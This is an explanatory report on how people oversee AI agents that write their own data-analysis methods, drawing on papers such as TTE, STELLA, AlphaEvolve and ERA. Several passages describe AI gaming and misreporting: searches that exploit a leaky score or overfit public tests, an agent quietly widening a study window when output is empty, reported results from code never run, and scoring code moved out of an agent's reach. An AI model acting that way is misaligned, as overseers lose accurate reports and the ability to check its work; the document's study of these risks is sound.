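# Oversight of AI systems that generate their own analytical methods during operation

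## How does an AI system that devises its own methods differ from a fixed pipeline?

Software that analyses data has traditionally followed a procedure that people wrote before the data arrived. For example, a laboratory program that turns blood readings into a risk score performs the same steps on every sample, and anyone who wants to check it can read those steps before it runs. Some AI systems instead devise their procedure as they work. Given a question and a dataset, they write code, run it, look at the result and write more code, and the procedure may differ the next time. Biologists already have such systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) reviews a range of them, including AutoBA, which plans an analysis of molecular data, writes and runs the code and repairs it when it fails, and CellVoyager, which explores the gene activity of single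 cells and uses each finding to guide the next analysis.

A method is the ordered set of cleaning rules, calculations, models and checks that turns data into a conclusion. A fixed pipeline is a system that handles every case with a method people set before use. Run time is the period when a system is working on a task, after its developers have trained and released it.

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as running code, with each step depending on the last result. The model itself only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how the harness gives the model a list of available tools, detects when a reply requests one, asks the user for permission if the tool is sensitive, and continues until the model's reply indicates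 that the task is complete. A language model can also be one step in a fixed pipeline, for instance to extract diagnoses from doctors' notes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that people laid down in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use.

The trace is the record of a run's prompts, written reasoning, code, outputs, files and calls. Oversight means monitoring what a system does, testing it before and during use, and being able to limit or stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

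### One question, four systems

Suppose a hospital research group wants to know whether a blood marker measured at admission predicts sepsis within 48 hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The group has 4,000 patient records, each with the marker value, sample time, age, vital signs, other laboratory results and later diagnoses.

Whether a marker appears to predict sepsis can depend on the method used to analyze the patient records. To define that method, someone has to decide what to do with records that lack a marker value, whether to count patients who already had sepsis on arrival, how to date the onset of sepsis in the others, whether to adjust for age and kidney function, and which statistical model should link the marker to sepsis.

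With a fixed pipeline, the group's statistician makes all the analytical decisions beforehand. Her script drops records without a marker value, removes patients who arrived with sepsis, and fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to three quarters of the remaining records. It then uses the other quarter to measure how well the model separates patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The regression estimates its coefficients from the data, but the script already specifies how to estimate them.

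An adaptive model is one whose parameters or performance change after release. Suppose the hospital has a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis from the marker and the vital signs. Its developers feed it the 4,000 records in order of admission and let it adjust its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, after every 500. After eight updates, it may estimate a different risk for the same patient than at the start, but it still takes the same inputs and passes them through the same layers.

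An agent could replace the network and call any of twelve functions that the statistician has written and checked, such as dropping incomplete records, filling the gaps with estimates, or fitting a logistic regression. The agent reads the question, calls a function that summarises the data, and then chooses what to call next. It may drop the incomplete records in one run and fill them in on the next. Twelve functions allow 12⁵ = 248,832 different sequences of five calls, not counting the settings that each function accepts. Most of those sequences are senseless and the agent would rarely produce them, but testing them all is impractical.

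In the last version, the group gives an agent the data file, the question and a Python interpreter, with no ready-made analysis functions. The agent might find from the timestamps that some samples were taken after the first dose of antibiotics and write a rule to exclude them. It might then write a routine for missing values, fit a curve where the statistician would have fitted a line, and devise a check to see whether the result holds for older patients. Each of these steps could be defensible, but none of them existed before the agent started the analysis.

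| System | Fixed before use | Decided during the run | What a reviewer can inspect beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Every cleaning rule, calculation, model and check | Nothing beyond the values that the rules produce | The whole method, including its behaviour on artificial records with a known answer |
| Adaptive model | Inputs, layout of the network, rule for updating | New weights after each batch | The starting version, the updating rule, the test that each new version must pass |
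| Agent that selects among given tools | The tools, the language model, the instructions | Which tools to call, in what order, with what settings | Each tool separately, but not the sequence |
| Agent that writes its own analysis | The language model, the instructions, access to data, the computing environment | Cleaning rules, calculations, models and often the checks | Everything around the method, including any outside check that will accept or reject the result, but not the method |

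### Changing weights and changing methods

With both the adaptive network and the code-writing agent, a reviewer cannot see in advance exactly what will process the data, but for different reasons. The network's calculation keeps the same form while the numbers in it change. The agent writes a new calculation, using a language model whose own numbers stay fixed.

Let x be the records, m the method and y the conclusion. A fixed pipeline computes y = m(x) with the same m every time. An adaptive model computes y = mₜ(x), where t counts the updates. In a code-writing agent, an unchanged language model f takes the question q and the records and produces a method for each case, m = f(q, x). The computer then runs that method, y = m(x). In practice these two stages alternate many times, because each piece of code depends on what the last piece returned.

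A locked model can still generate methods. An educational glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has no legal force, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The opposite, which the glossary also calls an "adaptive model", has a defined learning process that changes its behaviour as new data come in. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, use "adaptive" more broadly, to include periodic retraining and recalibration as well as continuous learning.

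A language model with frozen weights has the second of the FDA's properties, not changing with use, at least in its parameters. Whether it has the first, giving the same result for the same input, is less certain, because deployed language models commonly choose their words partly at random. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a small coding agent built on the model Gemma 4 31B and found that outcomes flipped between identical runs on 19% of tasks. That figure comes from one small model and may not apply to others, but it shows that results can vary even when the weights stay the same.

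Even if engineers removed all the randomness, so that the model was locked in the full sense of the glossary, the sepsis agent would still write one analysis for these 4,000 records and another for the 4,000 that the hospital collects next year, because the input would be different. The FDA's definition concerns only the relation between input and output, so the output can be a program that calculates risks just as well as a risk itself. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a hospital that the model has not changed since approval, even if the system has never used the same method twice.

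### A method used once and a method kept

Suppose the agent writes a routine for missing values that wrongly treats "below the detection limit" as zero. If the agent discards its code at the end of the run, the mistake affects one study. If it saves the routine in a tool library, a stored set of functions that it can call again, every later study that uses the routine will have the same error.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes an agent system by four parts: its architecture, which sets the flow of control; its underlying model; its context, meaning prompts and memory; and its tools. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The survey counts a system as "self-evolving" only if it makes changes that come from its own experience and persist, affecting what it does later. An agent that writes a new sepsis analysis and then discards it, even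 if the analysis is inventive, does not meet that condition.

Keeping a method for reuse can greatly improve an AI system's results. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with a written memory that carries over from one problem to the next. In the simpler of its two designs, the model answers problem i using the problem and the current memory, yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ), and a second prompt then revises the memory using that answer, Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ). The model's weights never change. One test used 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of them with a minimal prompt, and 19% with detailed instructions, the option of running Python code and an empty memory. When the memory carried over between puzzles, it solved 99%, because early in the sequence it wrote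 a short program that tries every combination, then retrieved and reran that program on later puzzles.

The saved program may not account for all of the rise from 19% to 99%, because the second design, which produced the 99%, also shows the model its three most similar earlier problems with their answers. The puzzle also suits this approach because one program solves every instance of it, which nobody can expect of clinical questions. Under the same arrangement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A log of only the GPT-4o version would have been the same for the system that scored 19% and the one that scored 99%.

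The model that wrote a solution also judged, without an answer key, whether to keep it in memory, which is troubling for oversight. Suzgun and colleagues found that with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the memory filled up with flawed or incomplete strategies. However, people can read a saved method. Once they have reviewed it, given it a version number and arranged for the agent to reuse it unchanged, it becomes a frozen tool, and for that part of the work the system is again much like a fixed pipeline.

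### What assurance loses without a fixed method

Software assurance, the work of showing that a program does what it should, relies on the program in use being the same one that was tested. If engineers test version 2.3, the result is informative about every patient because every patient's data go through version 2.3. As Lee and colleagues point out, older medical-device rules assume that a manufacturer can establish safety and effectiveness at one point in time and that performance then stays stable. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that under US quality rules the trigger for new verification after release is a design change, and that the pass criteria should come from requirements written during design. When an agent writes a new analysis for each case, the method changes without any event that the manufacturer would log as a design change.

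An AI system that writes its own methods is harder to test than a fixed pipeline, because a test of Monday's code is evidence about Tuesday's code only if the agent behaves consistently. Testers also can't work through every possibility in advance. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that no one can list all the possible action sequences and failures before release. Monitoring is harder too, because it needs a baseline. If a fixed pipeline flags 8% of patients in March and 14% in April, something about the patients or their data has changed. If the method was also new in April, staff cannot tell from the figures whether the increase came from the method or from the patients and their data. A manager also has less control over the analysis. She can approve the steps of a fixed pipeline one by one. With a code-writing agent,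 she can decide in advance which files it may open and whether it may access the internet, and she can reject a result afterwards, but she has no list of calculations to approve.

### A boundary of degree

"Method-generating system" is a working label, not an established technical term, for a system that writes or assembles part of its method while handling a case. The boundary between these systems and fixed pipelines is not sharp. Even the statistician's script could include a rule that picks the best five variables out of forty, so that part of the analysis would depend on the data. The script would still be a fixed pipeline because a reviewer can read the rule.

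*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into five levels, though it acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on the levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on the flow of the program. At the second, the model chooses between branches, and at the third it picks a function and its settings. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next, and at the fifth it creates and runs new code. The sepsis agent with twelve functions is at the fourth level, and the one with the Python interpreter is at the fifth.

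In real systems, a tool can be so general that choosing its settings amounts to writing a method, which blurs the line between selecting a method and devising one. Some coding agents have little more than access to a command line, which will run any program they type into it. Formally, such an agent selects from a list of given tools, though the list may have only one entry. A regression function that accepts any formula as a setting blurs the same line on a smaller scale. When a supplier says that its agent uses only approved tools, it is useful to ask what the most general of those tools will accept as input.

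Mitchell, Ghosh and their co-authors label the top of the scale "fully autonomous" and put the system in control, although elsewhere in the paper they reserve the phrase for systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints. An agent that writes a sepsis analysis inside a sealed computing environment, for a statistician who will read the code before anyone acts on the answer, generates its own method but controls very little else. Ang and colleagues similarly point out that a system may be able to change a statistical model without having the authority to alter the primary analysis.

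An agent can also drift along the scale within a single run. It may switch tools because the first one would not install, or loosen a threshold because the output was empty. Repairing a broken file path does not change the method. But if the sepsis agent gets an empty table and widens the window from 48 hours to 72, it has changed the question it is answering. Either repair may be a one-line edit in the code.

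## How does a system build a new method while it is running?

The simplest way for an agent to build a method is to write a script, run it and repair it until it gives an answer. Some systems also save the functions they write and reuse them on later problems. Others write hundreds of candidate programs, score each one and keep developing those that score best.

### Writing and repairing code for a single case

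The sepsis agent with the Python interpreter starts from the question and a list of the columns in the data file. It writes a first script, and the harness runs it and returns the output to the model, including any error message. If the script uses the column name "marker" but the column is named "mrk_val" in the file, Python stops with an error that identifies the missing column, and the agent corrects the script. The next version might run but print an empty table, because one file stores patient numbers as text and another stores them as integers. The agent converts them and tries again. After a few such rounds, the script prints an estimate of how well the marker predicts sepsis, and the agent writes up the result.

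The agent uses error messages to guide this loop, but they only show that code has failed to run. If the script counts patients who arrived with sepsis as new cases, Python raises no error, and the marker may look more useful than it is. The agent will fix that mistake only if the model detects it when rereading the code or the output.

*STELLA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a biomedical system that gives this checking to a separate agent. A Developer Agent writes and runs the Python code, and a Critic Agent reviews the intermediate results. In the paper's example, about cancers that become resistant to chemotherapy, the Critic Agent flags a hypothesis as correct but not actionable because it describes which genes changed without explaining what controls them. An error message would not have revealed this problem. However, the Critic Agent is also a language model, so its approval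 comes from the same kind of system that produced the work.

In *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), writing a new program for each problem improved results only slightly. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 27% when it reasoned in words and 31% when it wrote a program. The researchers mainly studied what happens when the system keeps its code.

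### Building a tool library during use

Tool-making agents go back to at least 2023. Lu and colleagues trace their development from CREATOR (2023), in which a language model writes a custom tool for the problem at hand, to LATM ("large language models as tool makers", 2024), which makes its tools in a separate phase before it solves anything. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, kept the code it wrote in a growing library of skills. Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, applies the same idea to scientific calculation.

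In TTE, problems P₁, P₂, … arrive one after another, and Lₜ is the library when problem Pₜ arrives. The stated objective is to choose the libraries that maximise

Σₜ [ 1(Pₜ is solved with Lₜ) − λ·|Lₜ| ]

where the first term is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, |Lₜ| is the number of functions in the library, and λ is a small cost per function. A system that maximised this sum would solve as many problems as possible with as few functions as possible. Finding the true maximum would mean comparing an enormous number of possible libraries, so TTE improves the library one problem at a time.

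One of the paper's examples illustrates the loop. The problem is to find the molar mass (the mass of one mole) of a gas with a density of 1.23 kg/m³ at 330 K and 20 kPa. The answer key gives 169 g/mol.

TTE first splits the problem into steps that a program can carry out. Here there are four: convert the density to grams per litre, convert the pressure to pascals, calculate the volume of one mole, and multiply that volume by the density. For each step Oᵢ, the system then searches the library for a function whose written description resembles the description of the step. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. The rule for choosing a tool T* is:

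T* = the function in L most similar to Oᵢ, if that similarity is at least τ; otherwise, a newly generated function

A low threshold τ leads the system to reuse functions that don't quite fit, while a high one leads it to keep writing near-copies of functions it already has. In the gas problem, the library had good matches for both conversions and for the final multiplication. It also had general gas-law functions, but none that gave the volume of a mole directly from pressure and temperature, so the best match fell below τ and the model wrote a new function. It computes Vₘ = RT/P, where R is the gas constant, and converts the result to litres.

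A new function must pass three checks before it enters the library, and Lu and colleagues write the probability that it is valid as the product P(syntax) × P(execution) × P(domain). The syntax check confirms that the code is well-formed Python, and the execution check confirms that it runs. The domain check covers scientific validity, so a function that returns a negative volume, for example, should fail it. The prompt also requires the model to supply a small test example with each function, so a model that gets a formula wrong may write a test that contains the same mistake. If a function fails a check, the system doesn't save it and instead reasons in words or writes a one-off program, so the user may still get an answer.

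TTE then breaks each accepted function into smaller ones. A long script that calculates the area of a silver-plated tray from an electric current is useful for little else, but a function that divides a volume by a thickness also works for paint. The system adds each small function only if its similarity to every existing one is below 0.8. When the library grows past its capacity, which was 500 functions in the experiments, the system deletes those it has rarely used. Frequent use does not prove that a function is correct, so pruning can remove a sound function for a rare problem and keep a flawed one that the system uses often.

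Lu and colleagues also model the size of the library over time. If g is the maximum rate at which the system writes functions, K the number that would cover the whole field, and r the share that it prunes per unit of time, then

dL/dt = g(1 − L/K) − rL

and the size settles at L* = gK/(g + rK). The contents do not settle in the same way. At that size the system still writes rL* new functions per unit of time to replace the ones it deletes. Someone who reviewed the whole library in March could find many unfamiliar functions in June, even though the total had not changed.

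With the new function in place, TTE gave the correct molar mass of 169 g/mol. Without tools the model had answered 76.9, and when it searched the library with the whole question instead of the separate steps, it answered 173. But the published record of the run is inconsistent. It gives the volume of a mole as 13.738 litres, while the printed function returns 137.2 for the same inputs, and 13.738 times the density is 16.9, not 169. The mismatch may be a copying error, or it may come from the prompt's instruction to "simulate" running the code and write down the result. A language model that follows this instruction can report a number that appears to come from the function even though the code was never run.

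### How much the library helped

Lu and colleagues report results for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, unless they state otherwise. They also tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three were old by January 2026. A stronger model might gain less from a library because it makes fewer mistakes when writing code from scratch, or it might gain more because it fills the library with better functions.

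The comparison covered SciBench, a broader science test called SciEval, and SciEvo, a new benchmark of 1,590 tasks with a library of 925 tools. TTE started with an empty library. Besides CREATOR, the systems it was compared with included KTCE, which builds its toolset in advance, and CheMatAgent, which has a fixed library for chemistry and materials science.

| Approach | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
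|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| One program per problem | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| CREATOR | 27% | 22% | 49% |
| KTCE | 37% | 24% | 55% |
| CheMatAgent | 34% | 23% | 56% |
| TTE, empty library at start | 45% | 30% | 62% |

TTE scored highest on all three, by 6 to 8 percentage points over the next best system. The gain over using no tools is less certain. It is 29 points on SciEvo in the main comparison, but in the same paper's breakdown by subject, GPT-3.5-turbo scores 50% to 55% without tools, and a library of up to 500 functions adds only about 4 to 12 points to that. In the same breakdown, GPT-4o without tools unexpectedly scores lower than the older GPT-3.5-turbo in every subject.

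A library of functions for materials science also helped the system somewhat in chemistry. It solved 53.5% of chemistry problems without tools, 56.1% with the materials science functions alone, and 59.5% when it could add new ones.

A larger library was not always better. GPT-4o's accuracy in chemistry fell from 63.8% with up to 100 functions to 57.8% with up to 500. Lu and colleagues explain this with a formula for the chance of retrieving the one right function from a library of N:

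P(N) = ∫ F(s)^(N−1) f(s) ds

Here f(s) is the probability density of the right function's similarity score, and F(s) is the chance that any given wrong function scores below s. Each added function is another that could outscore the right one. If each wrong function independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, retrieval would succeed 91% of the time with 100 functions and 61% with 500. Two gas-law functions with slightly different assumptions can have nearly identical descriptions, so the system may well retrieve the wrong one.

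### A benchmark made by the system it tests

The 925 tools in SciEvo's library are functions that TTE itself wrote. Lu and colleagues took seed questions from SciBench, SciEval and a private materials-science dataset, kept those that needed several steps of calculation, and ran TTE on them, starting with an empty library. A benchmark made this way is likely to favour problems that split neatly into small Python functions, because TTE splits every problem that way.

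TTE's lead in accuracy is about as large on SciBench and SciEval as on SciEvo, so the figures show no obvious advantage on its own benchmark. But SciBench and SciEval also supplied seed questions, so they are not fully independent tests. The reuse figures differ more. The system successfully reused 99% of its functions at least once on SciEvo, compared with 89% on SciBench and 48% on SciEval.

The answer key matters more for real research. When SciEvo was built, a function stayed in the library only if it had helped to reach the known correct answer. A chemist with a new compound, or the hospital group with its 4,000 records, has no such answer. The objective has the same difficulty, because its first term counts solved problems, and nobody may know which problems the system has solved while it is in use. Only the checks on syntax, execution and domain remain, and a function can pass all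 of them and still be wrong for the problem.

An answer key can also be wrong. Another worked example in the paper asks how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits on a tray in 8 hours. TTE's answer was 31.6 g, and the key gives 33.98 g. The paper marks TTE's answer correct, although it is 7% off the key and the stated tolerance for numerical answers is one part in 100,000. Both figures are far too low. The charge that flows in 8 hours is 243,648 coulombs, as calculated in SATHEE's *Electrochemistry 1 Question 36*, an exam-preparation page with the same problem. TTE's record has 30,500 coulombs, about one hour's worth. Each mole of electrons deposits one mole of silver, or 107.9 g, according to the University of Calgary's *Quantitative Aspects of Electrolysis*, so the correct mass is about 272 g. The version of the system that searched with the whole question answered 285.6 g, which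 is within 5% of the correct mass, but the paper marks it wrong.

The mistake in the charge came from the first step, where TTE multiplied the current by the time using a function already in the library, not one it wrote for this problem. If that function was sound but received the wrong number of hours, a reviewer who read only the library would have missed the mistake. If the seed questions include an item like this one, the filter rewards whatever reproduces the error in the answer key.

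### STELLA's templates and tools

STELLA saves plans as well as code. Its Template Library holds written outlines of successful workflows, and its Tool Ocean holds functions for querying databases, connections to specialised biological models, and analysis scripts. The Manager Agent retrieves a template and draws up a plan, the Developer Agent carries it out, and the Critic Agent looks for gaps. When the Critic Agent identifies a missing capability, the Tool Creation Agent finds or builds a tool that provides it.

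A later paper by Jin, Xu and colleagues, also titled *STELLA*, illustrates the cycle with a request for the ten genes most strongly linked to Parkinson's disease in a public database. On the first pass, the Developer Agent downloaded the file, searched for approximate matches to the disease name and filtered the genes by score. The critic pointed out that this code was improvised and did not use a lasting tool. STELLA then saved a seven-step template for such queries and specified a reusable function that also records which version of the database it used. The second pass returned the same ten genes, so the benefit in this case was a better record and less work on similar queries later.

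A template constrains a later run less than a saved function does. The template "Filter the genes by score, then rank them" doesn't specify how to handle ties, missing scores or alternative names, so the Developer Agent may write different code for these each time. A bad template can also affect more runs than a bad function, because it shapes the plan for every problem that resembles the original.

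Jin and colleagues assembled 47 tasks from ten biomedical fields to measure tool-making. STELLA scored 4.01 out of 5 on average, ahead of the biomedical agent Biomni at 3.33, Claude 4 Opus at 3.26 and GPT-5 at 3.24. STELLA ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Technical accuracy makes up 25% of the score, clarity of communication makes up 20%, and domain knowledge, analysis and innovation make up the rest. Software did the scoring, and three researchers checked a subset. The detailed results include a 5.095 on the 5-point scale, which suggests the checking missed some errors. Eleven of the tasks are variants of one job, designing primers for copying DNA. STELLA had the lowest score of all nine systems, 1.87 against Biomni's 4.07, on joining two DNA fragments by a standard method called Gibson assembly.

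These scores can't show how much the saved templates and tools contribute, because the systems compared with STELLA also use different models, tools and prompts. The first STELLA paper has more direct evidence. Accuracy on 50 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, rose from 14% to 26% as Jin and colleagues increased the number of trials ninefold, and they attribute the rise to experience. But a system with nine times as many attempts has more chances to find and correct its mistakes even if it saves nothing. Running the same number of trials with the library emptied after each one would have separated the two effects.

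### Search guided by a score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, builds methods by trial and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. People supply instructions, starting code, and an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. The system draws earlier programs from a database and uses a language model to modify them. It then compiles the new versions and runs the evaluator on each. Only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database as material for the next round. The selection also favors variety, for example in code length or complexity, so that the database doesn't fill with copies of one early success.

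People can set many of the constraints on a new method in advance. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that model how players behave in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Every program had to accept the same inputs, return the same kind of output, and use at most ten adjustable parameters, but the system determined how the program computed its output.

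The candidate program can be a procedure that searches for answers instead of the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this approach, in which the evaluator gives the program a fixed amount of time and scores the best construction it finds.

The usefulness of scored search depends on how closely the score s(p) of a program p matches the goal g(p) that people have. In some mathematical problems the two are the same. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without certain patterns. A computer can check for the patterns and count the ones, and a higher count is what the mathematicians want. Many of the discoveries that researchers claim for scored search concern problems of this kind.

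For the sepsis question, the hospital group could score each program by how well it separates patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, using the quarter of the records set aside for testing. Doctors often give antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, so a program that used the time of the first dose as a predictor would score very well, but it would be useless for early warning because doctors would already suspect sepsis by then. The search would still favour it over a lower-scoring program that did not rely on the doctors' suspicion.

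Even without a loophole of this kind, the top score among many candidates tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose each program's score is its true value plus a random error, s(p) = g(p) + e(p). If 1,000 programs are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.032 on average. With ten programs, the excess would be about 0.015. Real candidates descend from one another and share much of their error, so the excess is usually smaller, but it still grows as the search goes on.

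*ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists designing an "unhackable evaluator" by hand as the first step of the AlphaEvolve procedure. Few evaluators outside mathematics are likely to achieve this aim.

A program's score can rise during a search while the program itself gets worse, as Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs of four search frameworks on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests, with 100 rounds of search in each run. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the real ranking. When the researchers rescored the winning programs on the private tests, two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they had improved on the public tests at the expense of the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained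 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 although its public score had gone up. The private comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, which is enough to show that this can happen but too few to rank the frameworks.

The same records show that much of the later search in the mathematics runs amounted to tuning numerical settings rather than finding new methods. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of these runs, kept their structure, and let a standard optimisation routine adjust the settings in 24 trials. In 13 of the 15 cases that they compared with the end of the run, the adjusted program equalled or beat the best program from the full search. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The prevalence of tuning is partly good news for reviewers,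 because a changed constant is easier to check than a new algorithm.

Rerunning the search does not recover the same program. The researchers picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran and typically reached 76% of the original score, but their code almost never matched the original. Anyone who wants to examine or reuse a particular program therefore has to save the program itself, not just the prompt.

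### What stays readable

AlphaEvolve-style scored search leaves the language model unchanged, so what the search finds is all in the code. A reader can trace the winning program back through its ancestors and see which edits raised the score. Why the model proposed those edits cannot be read from the code, and any explanation the model wrote may not give the real reason. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* contrasts this kind of search with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem during the search. Such a system may still output a readable program, but part of what it has learned is stored only in its changed weights.

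A one-off script is as readable as a winning program from a search, if somebody keeps it. TTE leaves a record of its functions and steps, but in the silver problem no function converts moles of electrons to moles of silver. The record labels that step "Logic Reasoning" and gives only the result. STELLA's templates are plain text and easy to read, but they leave many of the choices in the analysis to the model that writes the code.

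## What have such systems achieved in science and medicine?

Most achievements that developers report for method-generating systems are higher scores on a benchmark, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Such scores are the weakest of four levels of evidence. The sepsis agent would have a benchmark result if it wrote a program that beat the statistician's regression on the quarter of the records kept for testing. The second level is confirmation on new data, which the group would have if the program did equally well on the 4,000 patients whom the hospital admits next year. For a claim about molecules or cells, a laboratory experiment can provide this confirmation. The third level is independent replication, in which a team at another hospital comes to the same conclusion with its own patients. The highest level is evidence from care, for example that patients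 do better when their doctors use the program.

The medical evidence so far comes almost entirely from research data and public statistics, not from the treatment of patients.

### What people supplied

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system from Google, writes analysis programs through a search guided by a score. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies the data, a description of the problem and the code that computes the score, and often a summary of a published method as a starting idea. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. One of the journal's referees had objected that the user still had to provide the scoring and that the manuscript did not explain how a scientist would design it (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

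People also did a large part of the work behind DALE, a program that finds short patterns in DNA. As Smith (2026) describes in *The Little Scientist*, the coding agent had to write down a hypothesis and predict the new score before each change to the code, then compare the prediction with the result. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a different way to look at the problem. The agents wrote the algorithm, but Smith, an independent researcher, chose the problem, built the benchmark and designed the feedback.

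Smith stopped his first search after 49 consecutive runs without an accepted improvement. He found that the artificial test data predicted performance on real DNA poorly, and that his software was deleting a diagnostic report before the agent could read it. He switched to real data, restored the report and moved the scoring code out of the agent's reach. In the next 11 experiments, the score rose from 0.312 to 0.709. Smith attributes the difference between the two phases entirely to these repairs.

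The Medical AI Scientist covers more of the research process. It proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*). How much of the method it generates depends on the mode. In the first mode it reimplements a method from an existing paper, in the second it develops an idea from papers and a dataset that people chose, and in the third it starts from a single question. In a second-mode study of diabetic eye disease, people supplied the task, three reference papers, the images and code to load them, earlier results for comparison, and an ethics statement.

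### Higher scores on benchmarks

ERA's best-known result concerns single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. When laboratories pool such data, differences in equipment and handling can be mistaken for biological differences. Batch-integration programs are designed to remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then tested them on six others from the public benchmark OpenProblems, with 1.7 million cells in total. The benchmark combines 13 measures, and in July 2025 it listed 15 leading published methods.

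ERA produced 87 programs from different starting ideas, and 40 of them scored higher than every published method on the leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Scored above every published method |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, or one published method | 11 | 6 |
| A combination of two of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a Google research tool | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

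The paper's abstract describes all 40 as novel methods, which overstates the novelty of the six in the first row. Ten of the 11 programs in that row implement methods that people had already described. The programs in the first two rows, which build mainly on such methods, beat the leaderboard 53% of the time, compared with 24% for those based on ideas from the two Google tools. ERA was therefore most successful when it improved and combined existing work.

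The prompt for the top program described BBKNN, a published method that links each cell to its nearest neighbours in every batch. At the 429th attempt, the search added a step from another published method, ComBat, which removes broad shifts between batches before BBKNN links the cells. The result scored 14% above ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard. Aygün and colleagues then edited the code by hand and found that the added step also improved the original BBKNN. This test is more informative than the score because it isolates the part of the method that caused the improvement. The 14% probably overstates the program's advantage a little, since it is the highest of 87 results on the same six datasets.

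A lead on a benchmark can also be brief. ERA outperformed every entry on a time-series forecasting leaderboard on 18 May 2025. The referee who reviewed that claim named three strong systems missing from that snapshot, and objected that readers would wrongly take ERA's result as the new state of the art.

DALE's benchmark concerns transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs. For each protein, the program receives about 200 stretches of DNA that the protein attached to in an experiment, and has to find the motif. Smith scored each motif by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real stretch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen shuffled copy, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 132 proteins, DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME, a standard program for the task, averaged 0.803. DALE did better on 88 proteins and worse on 44. It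 was also 11 times faster, but the speed test used a version translated into C, a faster language than the agent's original Python.

Fifteen of the 132 proteins had guided DALE's development. Without them, the averages are 0.837 and 0.797, so the lead does not come from those 15. (Smith also gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for this comparison, which the signed-rank test he used cannot produce when 38 of 117 proteins favour STREME. The p-value must be a mistake, but the averages do not depend on it.)

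The choice of comparison matters more. Smith repeated the test on 53 proteins, replacing the shuffled copies with random stretches of the human genome, which is more realistic. DALE scored an AUROC of 0.891 and STREME 0.863. The best program written by people was MEME, which is older and much slower, and it scored 0.881, only 0.010 below DALE. On the strictest comparison with a database of known motifs, DALE's first choice matched for 50% of proteins and STREME's for 62%. Smith thinks this is because STREME tends to find wider motifs, which overlap more with the database entries. A biologist who wants the motif itself may still prefer STREME, despite its lower AUROC.

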